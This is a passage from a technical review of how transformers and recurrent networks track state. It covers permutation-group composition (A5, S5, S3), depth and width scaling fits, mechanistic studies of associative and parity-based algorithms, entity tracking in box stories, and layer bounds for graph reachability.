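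A5 is as hard as S5 in this sense and has half as many elements, which is why *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) calls it a minimal benchmark for hard state tracking. The paper's recurrent network solves A5 with one or two layers, while the attention models it is compared with need more layers for longer sequences. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that some recurrent designs now solve A5 almost perfectly, so the task no longer helps researchers choose between them. The task also only rearranges five fixed objects, so it leaves out much of what tracking involves in ordinary text, where new people and objects keep appearing and the relations between them change.

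### Logarithmic depth for any regular language

A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts, such as the strings with an even number of 1s. The scan by Liu and colleagues composes the functions that the symbols apply to the automaton's states, which lets it recognise any such language in ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for strings of length *n*. However, it needs different weights for each length, a special position encoding, and layers without the usual residual connections.

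Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a more standard transformer can recognise any regular language in logarithmic depth. One fixed set of weights works for every input length n. The network applies a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then applies nine final layers.

Their construction multiplies neighbouring blocks in a binary tree. At first, every position is active and holds its own element. In each round, each active position copies the product stored at the previous active position and uses the MLP as a multiplication table to combine it with its own. Every second active position then becomes inactive, so the remaining ones hold products of blocks twice as long.

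A symbol at the end of the string collects the blocks that have no partner. With 100 elements, two rounds leave 25 blocks of four, and the end symbol takes the last one. When three blocks of 32 remain, it takes the last of those and multiplies it in front of what it already holds. It then does the same with the remaining block of 64, which completes the product because 64 + 32 + 4 = 100.

Much of the depth goes into bookkeeping. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so replacing an old product means working out what to subtract. Each position must also determine whether it stays active, which depends on whether the number of active positions up to that point is odd or even. With the same weights in every round, this calculation needs a seven-layer procedure for division. If each layer can have its own weights, the designer can build the answer into them, and the depth falls to

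4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

The formula gives 33 layers for 100 elements and 45 for 1,024. Merrill and Sabharwal also use it in reverse to calculate that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000. These figures leave out the formula's rounding, which lowers the guaranteed lengths to 64 and 262,144.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed depth is enough for A5 products of every length, but this doesn't imply that depth must grow as fast as log *n*. With polynomial width and enough heads, a layer could gather about log *n* elements and look up their product in a very large table. Depth would then grow in proportion to log *n* / log log *n*, which is slightly slower than log *n*.

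Under the same assumption, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain of thought with only a logarithmic number of tokens can't replace the extra depth. There are only polynomially many such chains, so a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and pick out the one the model would generate. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result that a number of tokens proportional to the input length is enough for every regular language.

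### The measured cost of a longer product

To measure how much depth and width help in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without repeated blocks, on 100 million A5 sequences of various lengths. One series had 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers, all with width 512. The other had six layers and a width of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. They defined a model's effective length as the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate, and kept only the best run for each combination of depth and width. They fitted these two equations:

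depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2 log₂ width − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

The first equation gives a maximum length of about 23 elements for six layers and about 313 for 24 layers. The second gives about 9, 16, 23 and 30 elements for widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, so doubling the width adds about seven elements.

Going from six to 24 layers and doubling the width each multiply the number of parameters in the layers by about four. Starting from six layers and width 512, the extra depth takes the model from 23 elements to 313, while the extra width takes it only to 30. If the width equation held indefinitely, a six-layer model would need a width of about 700 trillion to reach 313.

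Seven elements per doubling is still far more than memorisation would achieve. A table with an entry for every sequence grows sixtyfold with each extra element, so doubling its size would add only about a sixth of an element to the sequence length.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their construction, and conclude that the models learned something of comparable efficiency. The totals, however, are far apart:

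| Layers in the trained model | Fitted length | Layers their construction needs | Layers the scan needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 25 | 5 |
| 12 | 55 | 29 | 6 |
| 18 | 132 | 37 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 41 | 9 |

The trained models used far fewer layers than the construction, so the similar slopes are weak evidence that they learned it. They also handled far shorter products than the scan, which could cover more than 16 million elements with 24 layers. The fitted curve therefore describes what the models learned in training, and transformers of the same depth can in principle handle much longer products.

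### How far to trust the fits

Taking the best run is reasonable if the question is whether training can find a solution at all, but it overstates what a typical run achieves. The number of runs per depth also varied, from three to eight. At 24 layers, five of the eight runs trained only on lengths up to 128 and reached that limit, so any longer result at that depth comes from the other three. The main text gives a maximum length of 1,024, but according to the appendix, training stopped at 128 in some runs and 512 in the rest.

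All the runs used a curriculum that started with sequences of length 2 and repeatedly doubled the length. In early attempts without it, the models couldn't learn from long sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that while a model still gets the early products wrong, the later positions mostly add noise to training.

The depths in the experiment span only a factor of four, which makes it hard to tell exponential growth from other kinds. If the effective length grew roughly with the square of the depth, it could also rise from 23 at six layers to 313 at 24. Between those depths, it would differ from the fitted exponential curve by a factor of at most 1.6, and an r² of 0.93 implies that the measured lengths typically differ from that curve by a factor of about 1.25. The width equation is based on only four points.

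The earlier results on A5 are a more serious problem for the depth equation. Liu and colleagues needed only seven layers for products of 100 elements, but the equation predicts an effective length of 27 at that depth. Their best run got more than 99% of positions right on average, so its accuracy was below 95% at no more than 20 of the 100 positions. If those positions came last, its effective length was at least 80. They trained directly on the full length and chose the best of 20 runs, and either choice may have helped. The figure of 4.8 layers per doubling therefore seems to depend on the training set-up.

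### An account based on order

Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, ask how large the error is when a model has too few layers to be exact. They use Lie algebra to measure how much the order of operations matters. For two matrices A and B, the difference AB − BA is zero if the order doesn't matter. Taking such differences repeatedly gives longer expressions that capture finer effects of order.

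A single layer whose operations can be applied in any order reproduces none of these effects. Heo and colleagues prove that *k* such layers can reproduce expressions with up to 2^k − 1 factors, which leaves an error of the order of

ε^(2^k)

Here ε is the total size of the changes over a short stretch of input and must be less than 1. If ε is 0.5, this quantity is 0.25 for one layer, 0.06 for two, 0.004 for three and 0.00002 for four. The error can still build up over many such stretches in a long input.

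Heo and colleagues show that ⌊log₂ T⌋ + 1 layers are enough to solve word problems exactly on up to *T* elements. But their construction needs an enormous state because it distinguishes between sequences even when they have the same product. The state's size grows like m^T / T for *m* different symbols, which is about 6 × 10^16 numbers for ten elements of A5. The scan avoids this by storing only the product of each block. The proofs cover state-space models, and the paper includes the transformer only for comparison.

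They then trained models with one to eight layers on A5 sequences of up to 128 elements and recorded the longest sequence each could handle with over 90% accuracy. The transformers needed roughly one extra layer each time the sequence length doubled, much less added depth than Merrill and Sabharwal found. However, the published plot leaves out models with more than four layers that did no better than shallower ones, which makes the trend look more regular.

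Deeper models were often hard to train. One recurrent network, Signed Mamba, reached products of 35 elements with five layers and only 36 with eight. In a related task, models predicted where a point on a sphere ends up after a series of rotations from A5, so their answers could be nearly right. The error fell with depth, but the results for deep transformers varied from run to run.

### Forty times the training

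A short reach could mean that a model needed more training. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, tested this on S5 with a two-layer transformer of width 256. Each sequence started with a random permutation, followed by up to 16 more from a fixed set of 12 that generates S5. They trained the same model for 5,000, 40,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, with three runs each. The longest runs used about 100 million sequences.

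After 40,000 training steps, the model solved products of up to six permutations. Training beyond 100,000 steps brought no further gain. Accuracy after 200,000 steps was about 10% at length 12 and no better than chance (under 1%, with 120 possible answers) at length 16 and above. This held in every run, although the training data included sequences of length 12 and 16.

Tirosh and colleagues also trained a version that feeds the model's output at each position into the input at the next, so that computation can continue across positions. With the same two layers and 40,000 training steps, it solved every length in the training range. Limited depth is therefore the most likely cause of the ordinary model's failure, since the task could be learned at that width and with that many examples.

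Six layers are not enough for moderately long products, at least in narrow models. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that two-layer and six-layer transformers of width 128 were exact on at most 14.4% of S5 sequences of length 40, which was within the training range, and on none of length 100 or above. By Merrill and Sabharwal's width equation, a six-layer model this narrow would handle products of only about nine elements of A5.

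### How much data each length takes

Transformers can struggle with longer sequences even when they have enough layers. Parity needs only one layer in theory, but Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a six-layer transformer needed far more training examples as the maximum length increased. The table shows the smallest training sets that were enough when every running total was labeled. The parity sequences varied in length, while those for addition modulo 5 were all the maximum length.

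| Task and model | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Parity, LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Addition modulo 5, transformer | 528 | 3,900 | 9,200 | 20,800 |
| Addition modulo 5, LSTM | 95 | 70 | 39 | 31 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a training set as large enough if at least one of 15 runs succeeded, so these figures are optimistic. The LSTM needed fewer examples when the sequences were longer, because a longer sequence contains more labelled steps and the network can reuse what it learns from any step.

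The number of possible states also matters. On addition modulo 75, the transformer needed 21,100 full-length examples for length 5 and 15.2 million for length 10. With modulus 100, it needed 23,600 for length 5 and never learned length 10, even with the maximum of about 16 million. The LSTM learned length 10 from 16,600 examples. A5 and S5 have similar numbers of states, 60 and 120.

These results make Merrill and Sabharwal's curve harder to interpret. They used 100 million sequences at every depth, so data rather than depth may have limited some of their models. Tirosh and colleagues' experiment makes this unlikely for two-layer models, but deeper models would need the same test.

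In another experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers carried over little from one length to another. They added longer sequences to the training set only after using up all the shorter ones. For parity with up to ten symbols, there are 1,020 sequences of length 2 to 9, or 816 after a fifth are set aside for testing. The transformer needed 856 examples, so it succeeded only once the training set included sequences of length 10. The LSTM needed seven examples, all two or three symbols long. The sharing factor used by Ebrahimi and colleagues showed the same pattern on S5 as on modular addition.

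## The algorithms inside models trained to compose permutations

A model's accuracy on long products doesn't show how it computes them. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside transformers trained to multiply permutations from S3 and S5 and found two methods. Both resemble an associative scan, but one first works out whether the product is even or odd.

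### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues started with four algorithms that a transformer could use in principle. The four permutations below, each written as a list of where each object goes, serve as an example for all of them:

a₁ = [2, 1, 3], a₂ = [2, 3, 1], a₃ = [1, 3, 2], a₄ = [2, 3, 1]

Both a₁ and a₃ swap two objects, so they are odd. Both a₂ and a₄ rotate all three objects by one place, which takes two swaps, so they are even. The running products are [2, 1, 3], [3, 2, 1], [2, 3, 1] and [3, 1, 2].

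Write h(t, l) for what position *t* holds after layer *l*, with h(t, 0) = aₜ. The sequential algorithm multiplies from left to right and completes one more position in each layer:

h(t, t − 1) = h(t − 1, t − 2) · aₜ

The associative algorithm is the scan that Liu and colleagues used in their proofs, with the distance between the combined positions doubling in each layer:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

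If there is no position that far back, the current position already has its full product and keeps it.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, layer 1 | a₁ | a₁a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
| Sequential, layer 2 | a₁ | a₁a₂ | a₁a₂a₃ | a₄ |
| Sequential, layer 3 | a₁ | a₁a₂ | a₁a₂a₃ | a₁a₂a₃a₄ |
| Associative, layer 1 | a₁ | a₁a₂ | a₂a₃ | a₃a₄ |
| Associative, layer 2 | a₁ | a₁a₂ | a₁a₂a₃ | a₁a₂a₃a₄ |

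In the associative algorithm, layer 1 computes a₁a₂ = [3, 2, 1] at position 2 and a₃a₄ = [2, 1, 3] at position 4. Layer 2 then multiplies these to get a₁a₂a₃a₄ = [3, 1, 2]. For 100 permutations, the associative algorithm needs seven layers, while the sequential algorithm needs 99.

The parallel algorithm is the fixed-depth method for S3, which has no counterpart for S5 unless TC0 equals NC1. It treats each permutation as a rotation by mₜ places, followed by a swap of the first two places if the permutation is odd. The swaps then act like the reversals of the walker on a ring of three cells:

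rotation of the product = ±m₁ ± m₂ ± … ± mₜ (mod 3)

A rotation's sign is minus when the number of earlier swaps is odd. In the example, the rotations are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and with their signs, they become 0, −1, −1 and +1. These add up to −1, which is the same as a rotation by two places. The two swaps cancel, so the answer is [3, 1, 2].

In the parity-associative algorithm, each position first computes the parity of its running product by counting the odd permutations so far, which takes a fixed number of layers. A scan then computes the "parity complement", the remaining information needed to identify the product. The example contains two odd permutations, so the product is even and must be [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 1] or [3, 1, 2]. If the complement records where object 1 ends up, its value here is place 3, which only one of these three permutations matches.

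A complement like this can't be merged on its own. In the example, a₁a₂ moves object 1 to place 3. The complement of a₃a₄ is "object 1 goes to place 2", which fits both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 3, 1], and these send an object in place 3 to different places. The parities resolve the ambiguity. The product is odd after two permutations and even after four, so a₃a₄ must be odd. It is therefore [2, 1, 3], which keeps the object in place 3 where it is. Li and colleagues don't specify how trained models merge complements, but suspect that the mechanism is brittle and may rely partly on memorisation.

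### What each algorithm should look like from inside

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They made a corrupted copy of a sequence by changing its first permutation, then ran the model on the copy while replacing the activations at positions 1 to *t* in one layer with those from the original run. If this restores the original prediction, the information about the first permutation was still somewhere in those positions at that layer. If the prediction doesn't change, the information had already moved to later positions.

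In a sequence of eight permutations, the sequential algorithm carries that information to positions 2, 3 and 4 after one, two and three layers. The associative algorithm carries it to positions 2, 4 and 8 after the same numbers of layers. The shortest prefix that restores the answer therefore grows linearly with depth for the sequential algorithm and exponentially for the associative one.

As a second test, Li and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer to predict the running product from the vector at each position, and another to predict only the product's parity.

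| Algorithm | Prefix that restores the answer | Products a probe can read after layer *l* | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer per layer | The first l + 1 | Readable along with the product, or not at all |
| Parallel | The whole sequence after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers | Readable everywhere after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Twice as long per layer | The first 2^l | Readable along with the product, or not at all |
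| Parity-associative | Twice as long per layer, with only partial recovery once the parity is known | The first 2^l | Readable everywhere after a fixed number of layers |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from averaging two cases. If the original and corrupted answers have the same parity, only the complement has to change, and patching gives the same pattern as for the associative algorithm. If the parities differ, the final position already stores the wrong parity after the first few layers. Restoring earlier positions then repairs the complement but not the parity, so the prediction moves only partway back to the original answer.

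### Two kinds of trained model

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations for both groups and set aside 10% for analysis. In most experiments, they started with Pythia-160M, a twelve-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it for 20 passes through the data to output the running product at every position. For comparison, they trained GPT-2 models, other sizes of Pythia, and models with random initial weights.

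The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Both clusters appeared for S3 and for S5, sometimes in runs that differed only in the order of the training data. Probing always placed a model in the same cluster as patching did.

No model showed signs of working step by step. Their accuracy already made pure left-to-right multiplication unlikely, because twelve layers would cover only thirteen permutations and the models were accurate on sequences of up to nearly 100. The result for S3 is more surprising, because the models used a fixed-depth method only for the parity, if at all.

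The models in the parity-associative cluster contain "parity heads", attention heads in early layers that attend mostly to odd permutations, as they would need to do to count them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The top two heads scored 90% and 86% in an S3 model of this type, and 84% and 81% in an S5 model. No head in the associative models scored above 6%. The strongest attention links in these models formed a rough tree with redundant and crossing branches, in which later layers connected positions that were further apart.

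In the last layers of the parity-associative S3 models, the vectors for the six possible products lie at the corners of a triangular prism. The three even products form one triangular face and the three odd products form the other. Parity is therefore one direction in the model's internal space, and the complement is a position in the plane at right angles to it. The edges between the faces pair each even product with an odd one, and the pairing varies from run to run, so the models don't all learn the same complement. In a three-dimensional view of one S5 model, the vectors form four clusters that depend on where object 1 ends up, with places 4 and 5 sharing a cluster. The other details of the product don't separate in so few dimensions.

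Both types of model are almost perfect up to a certain sequence length, usually close to the training length, and then their accuracy drops steeply. In associative models, accuracy on the product and on its parity falls below 98% at the same length, while in parity-associative models the parity stays accurate at longer lengths than the product does. Associative models learn faster and reach a lower loss, and they generally handle longer sequences.

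The models have probably learned something specific to the lengths they were trained on, which would explain the cutoff near 100 permutations. A shortage of layers doesn't explain it, since twelve rounds of doubling would cover 4,096 permutations. Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly found that, for S5, transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths.

### How much the signatures prove

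Li and colleagues stress that a model using one of these algorithms must show its signature, but other models may show it too. In some of their associative models, a linear probe can't read the parity at any layer, although another probe can read the product in the last layer. The product determines its parity, so the last layer must contain the parity in a form that a linear probe misses. A failed parity probe in an earlier layer is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't computed the parity.

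Patching is more informative because it changes what the model outputs, but the main experiments follow only the first permutation. Li and colleagues also deleted the activations at single positions throughout the sequence. In early layers, deleting almost any position damaged the answer. In later layers, the important positions were increasingly far apart, as expected from the tree. This shows that the model gathers information in a hierarchy, but not that each position holds an exact product of a stretch of permutations.

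The training set-up may also favour a scan. The model is trained to predict the correct product at every position, so it can learn to multiply two permutations from the label at position 2, three from the label at position 3, and so on. Transformers do much worse with less frequent feedback, both on S5 sequences with missing labels and on the Python sessions in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*.

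### What decides between the two methods

Associative models improve on parities and products together, while parity-associative models first learn the parity for the whole length of the sequence and only then extend the range over which they get the product right. This difference appears early enough that Li and colleagues could classify most of their later runs after only 10,000 training steps.

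Architecture and initial weights had the most effect on whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative method, and model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been trained on text first. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had been trained on text first, and the parity-associative method if they started from random weights. The two architectures differ in how they encode positions, whether attention and the MLP run one after the other or side by side, and whether the input and output share weights. Li and colleagues didn't test which of these differences matters.

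A preliminary task can override these tendencies. When a model was first trained to report only the parity of a sequence, it went on to learn the parity-associative method. This held even for pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have learned the associative method.

To push models toward the associative method, they generated documents that used the six elements of S3 as words. Each document mixed four "topics", and each topic favoured certain words. They first trained GPT-2 and Pythia models with random initial weights to predict the next word in these documents. When later trained to compose permutations, these models always learned the associative method. Training on words drawn uniformly at random had no such effect, so the statistical structure of the documents mattered. It is unclear why that structure discourages counting parities.

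Li and colleagues also tried lengthening the training sequences gradually, because parity seemed less useful for short sequences. Two of the five GPT-2 models became associative and three became parity-associative, much as before. All five were perfect after training on the first 25 positions. When training moved on to 50 positions, only the associative models could extend what they had learned.

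### Why parity might come first

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of what simple networks learn first. They study a two-layer network without attention that receives *k* group elements at once and must output their product.

The theory uses irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the elements' product, and it is irreducible if it can't be broken into smaller representations. S3 has three irreducible representations. The first assigns 1 to every permutation, the second assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, and the third assigns 2×2 matrices that rotate or reflect a triangle. The second shows only whether a permutation is even or odd, so a network needs the third to identify the product.

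In the theory, training starts with weights very close to zero. Each neuron slowly turns towards some part of the answer that the network doesn't yet produce. The neurons that match best suddenly grow, the loss drops, and the process repeats with what remains. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the winning neurons specialise in a single irreducible representation, namely the one not yet learned with the highest value of

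s^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2)

Here *n* is the size of the matrices, *s* measures how strongly the input encoding expresses the representation, and C is 1 for both non-trivial representations of S3 (some other groups have representations with C = 2). If each group element has its own input unit, *s* is the same for every representation. Parity's score is then 2^((k−1)/2) times that of the 2×2 matrices, so longer sequences more strongly favor learning parity first. The factor is 1.4 for products of two elements and 32 for products of eleven.

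This network is a poor way to compute long products. It can only add its inputs and apply a power to the sum, so multiplying two numbers takes a trick such as

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For *k* numbers, the trick uses all 2^k combinations of signs. Marchetti and colleagues' construction needs about 23 million neurons for ten elements of S3, and they prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. A network with log₂ k layers avoids this growth by multiplying pairs, and a recurrent network avoids it by taking *k* steps. These solutions are hand-built, and the proofs don't show that training finds them. Marchetti and colleagues leave transformers as an open problem.

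The theory matches the order of learning in the parity-associative models but not in the associative ones, which learn parities and products together. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, tested the score more directly with a group that combines S3 with addition modulo 3. They gave the two parts matching scores, but their transformers learned the addition accurately and only the parity of the S3 part, so the score can't be all that matters.

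### Models that get no further than parity

Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers from scratch on products of 100 elements from many groups. These models are exact for a short stretch at the beginning. After that, they narrow the answer down to a class of possible products and give every member of the class almost the same probability. For positions 17 to 100, class size predicts the accuracy very closely:

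| Group | Elements | What the model identifies | Products left | Accuracy when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 8 | 8 | The exact answer | 1 | 99% |
| S3 | 6 | Parity | 3 | 33.3% |
| A4 | 12 | One of three classes | 4 | 25.0% |
| S4 | 24 | Parity | 12 | 8.3% |
| S5 | 120 | Parity | 60 | 1.7% |
| A5 | 60 | Nothing | 60 | 1.7% |

These classes contain exactly the information that doesn't depend on the order of the sequence. Zhang and Li prove that for three or more elements, a model that only counts how often each element occurs can always determine the class but nothing more specific. Counts sometimes make one member of the class more likely than another, but for random sequences this advantage disappears as the length grows. In the groups they calculated, it was at most about 0.3 percentage points by the seventeenth element. Shuffling the earlier part of a sequence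 barely changed the trained models' predictions, so beyond the first few positions they apparently relied on counts.

For S3, S4 and S5, this amounts to the parity-associative algorithm with a scan that covers only a few positions. Neither more training nor more layers fixed this. An S4 model trained for five million updates was still accurate only on the first nine products, and three twelve-layer S5 models failed to learn the exact product. The twelve-layer models of Li and colleagues did much better, but they were wider and mostly started from pretrained weights, and nobody has isolated which difference matters.

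One possible obstacle is that the training signals within a class cancel out. If the model treats four products alike, examples with different correct products push the weights in different directions. In an A4 model, the combined signal for telling such products apart was only 1.6% as strong at position 40 as at its peak at position 5. But when Zhang and Li altered the gradients during training, the range of exact answers didn't increase, so they leave the cause open.

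Recurrent networks of similar size got past this stage. In A5, where counts are uninformative, six recurrent networks first learned to track two of the five objects. This leaves three possible products, so their accuracy levelled off near one third before rising to nearly 100%. In four of the six, three directions in the recurrent state encoded the two locations. Replacing the state's components along those directions with values from another sequence made the network continue from the other sequence's locations on at least 90% of later predictions.

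A network that reads one permutation at a time can easily track the locations of two objects. A scan can't work with those locations alone, because joining two stretches requires knowing where the second one sends whatever places the objects have reached after the first. Zhang and Li prove that a summary which can be merged across any two stretches must divide the products in a special way, as parity does. None of the standard transformers they surveyed went through a stage like tracking two objects. Some did learn finer classes than counts allow, but these could also be merged. The absence of such a stage was observed only in particular training runs, and the proofs don't rule out a transformer that tracks two objects.

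### State changes described in words

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary language. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) suggests that larger models fine-tuned on permutations would probably behave similarly, and reports that the team planned to study models without fine-tuning.

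In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined language models on stories about seven boxes. A typical story puts the apple in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". They did most of the analysis on CodeLlama-13B and ran further tests on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

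The models didn't keep an updated record of all the boxes. At the last word, probes for the location of every mentioned object were less than 30% accurate, against about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 90%, against 50% for guessing. If the models applied the changes one after another, that box's earlier contents would be easier to read in earlier layers, but they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant instructions in parallel once they know which box the question is about.

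They contrast this with the layer-by-layer composition that Li and colleagues found, and suspect the difference arises because the instructions name the objects. The tasks also differ in how much computation they require. To find the apple, a model needs only the last instruction that mentions it, however many came before. In a product of permutations, every step can change the effect of the ones before it. The box stories are therefore closer to Liu and colleagues' memory units, which need only one layer, than to S5.

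When a story says to remove an object from a box, the models mark the object as removed, regardless of which box was named. This works in the original stories because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if a story put the hat in Box 3 and then said to remove the hat from Box 0. CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such stories, and the larger Llama model did so in 49%. Erasing the mark in a single layer made the models include the hat again in about 60% of these failures or slightly more.

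Instructions to swap boxes come closer to the permutation task. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes patching experiments on 300 such examples. In these, the swap redirected the question from one box to the other, and later layers retrieved the object from the place where the story first mentioned it. The model didn't rely mainly on an updated list of contents. In a long series of swaps, each redirection would depend on the others, so the model would again have to compose permutations.

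## Graph reachability

In the reachability task, a model receives a graph, a start node *s* and a target node *t*, and must decide whether any path leads from *s* to *t*. Each item in pointer chasing has exactly one successor, but a node in a graph can link to several others or to none, so the model may have to follow many paths at once. When links work in both directions, the task is usually called connectivity. One case of connectivity is deciding whether the nodes form one ring or two, which is the problem behind the lower bound for k-hop induction.

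### Counting steps in a graph

The obvious algorithm marks the nodes that *s* links to, then the nodes that those link to, and so on. Each round depends on the result of the one before, so the nominal step count is the number of links on the shortest path from *s* to *t*. A larger graph does not necessarily require more steps. If a thousand nodes all link to one hub, no two of them are more than two links apart, while the ends of a chain of twenty nodes are nineteen links apart. The maximum step count for any pair in a graph is the graph's diameter, the longest shortest-path distance between two connected nodes.

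Path length measures the number of dependent steps only if each prompt gives a new graph. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on yes-or-no questions about a single graph that never appeared in the prompt. On a grid whose links run only right and up, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. A model that has learned the coordinates can therefore answer with two comparisons, however long the path is. The transformers were nearly perfect on such grids. On a graph of 100 nodes split into ten separate chains, accuracy on new pairs of nodes was only about 80%, and larger models did no better. Accuracy came close to 100% when the ten chains had 200 or more nodes in total, which also meant more training pairs.

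### Squaring the table of links

Pointer doubling also works on graphs if the table holds a yes or no for every pair of nodes instead of one successor per node. Let B_l(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2^l links leads from *i* to *j*. Then:

B₀(i, j) is true if i = j or i links to j

B_{l+1}(i, j) is true if B_l(i, k) and B_l(k, j) are both true for some node k

Three rounds cover all paths of up to eight links. A shortest path in a graph of *n* nodes has at most *n* − 1 links, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds are always enough.

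Merrill and Sabharwal turn this recurrence into a transformer with 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers. Each round takes two layers. In the first, a separate position for every triple (i, k, j) checks whether both halves of the path exist. In the second, the position for (i, j) uses attention to average the results for all triples with the same i and j, and the average is above zero if any result is true. Most of the other eighteen layers compute which pair or triple each position represents.

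By this formula, 32 layers can handle any graph with up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers can handle up to 2.1 billion nodes. But the construction needs *n*³ blank padding tokens in the prompt, which is about two million for 128 nodes and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer result has no practical meaning. The number of layers depends on *n* only because the network has to work for every graph with *n* nodes. If no shortest path has more than eight links, three rounds and 24 layers are enough for a graph of any size.

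### How one layer can triple the distance

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the graph distance a simplified transformer can handle can also triple with each layer. The graphs have two-way links, and the input has one position per node, which holds that node's row of the adjacency matrix A. An entry of A is 1 if the two nodes are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Because every node counts as linked to itself, an entry of A^m is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most *m* links apart. The model must give a positive output for every connected pair and for no other.

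The simplified model, called a Disentangled Transformer, has no MLPs, and each layer appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it. Attention scores pass through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU) instead of being turned into weights that add up to 1. With the simplest choice of weights, a layer with input *h* appends (h hᵀ)h / n. The first layer's input is the identity matrix I next to A, written [I, A], so it computes

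h hᵀ = I + A²

(h hᵀ) h = (I + A²) [I, A] = [I + A², A + A³]

A single layer therefore gets from A to A³. Attention multiplies matrices twice, once when it compares queries with keys and again when it collects the values. In terms of nodes, *i* attends to *k* if some node is within one link of both, so *k* can be two links away. Node *i* then copies *k*'s row, which extends one link further. In a chain of five nodes, the first node's row changes as follows:

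| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Node 5 is four links away, so its entry is still zero after one layer. The second layer does the same with A³ and obtains A⁹. After *L* layers the highest power is 3^L, so the model is right on every graph with diameter at most 3^L.

With five layers, the simplified model can follow paths of up to 243 links, which is enough for any graph of 128 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 32 layers for a graph of that size. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simplified model's vectors hold a whole row of the matrix and double in length with each layer, while Merrill and Sabharwal's vectors have a fixed length and the same weights work for graphs of every size.

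Ye and colleagues also prove that 3^L is the limit for models whose weights are all non-negative. Whatever the weights, the model gets some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 wrong, if graphs can have at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 nodes. The proof has two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive attention score to two unconnected nodes in some graph. This mistake depends on at most 4·3^(L−1) nodes. The model makes the same mistake on a new graph that keeps the links among those nodes and joins the unused nodes into a chain 3^L + 1 links long. In the second case, no layer makes such a mistake. Each layer can then at most triple the distance that information about a node travels, so the model misses the connection between the ends of a chain 3^L + 1 links long.

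Trained Disentangled Transformers hit the same limit, although nothing in training kept their weights non-negative. A two-layer model trained on random 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 links apart, and a three-layer model trained on random 64-node graphs was as accurate up to 27 links. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A more standard two-layer transformer, with MLPs and ordinary residual connections, was also reliable only up to 9 links. It still used a ReLU in its attention, so the exact factor of three may not carry over to language models.

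### Right on random graphs, wrong on two chains

A model can have enough layers for the correct method and still learn a different one. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of the more standard type on random graphs of 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of each possible link. On new random graphs of this kind, the models almost always got all 400 entries of the output right. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, the share with every entry right fell to nearly zero, even though the longest distance in these graphs is nine links, the most that two layers can cover.

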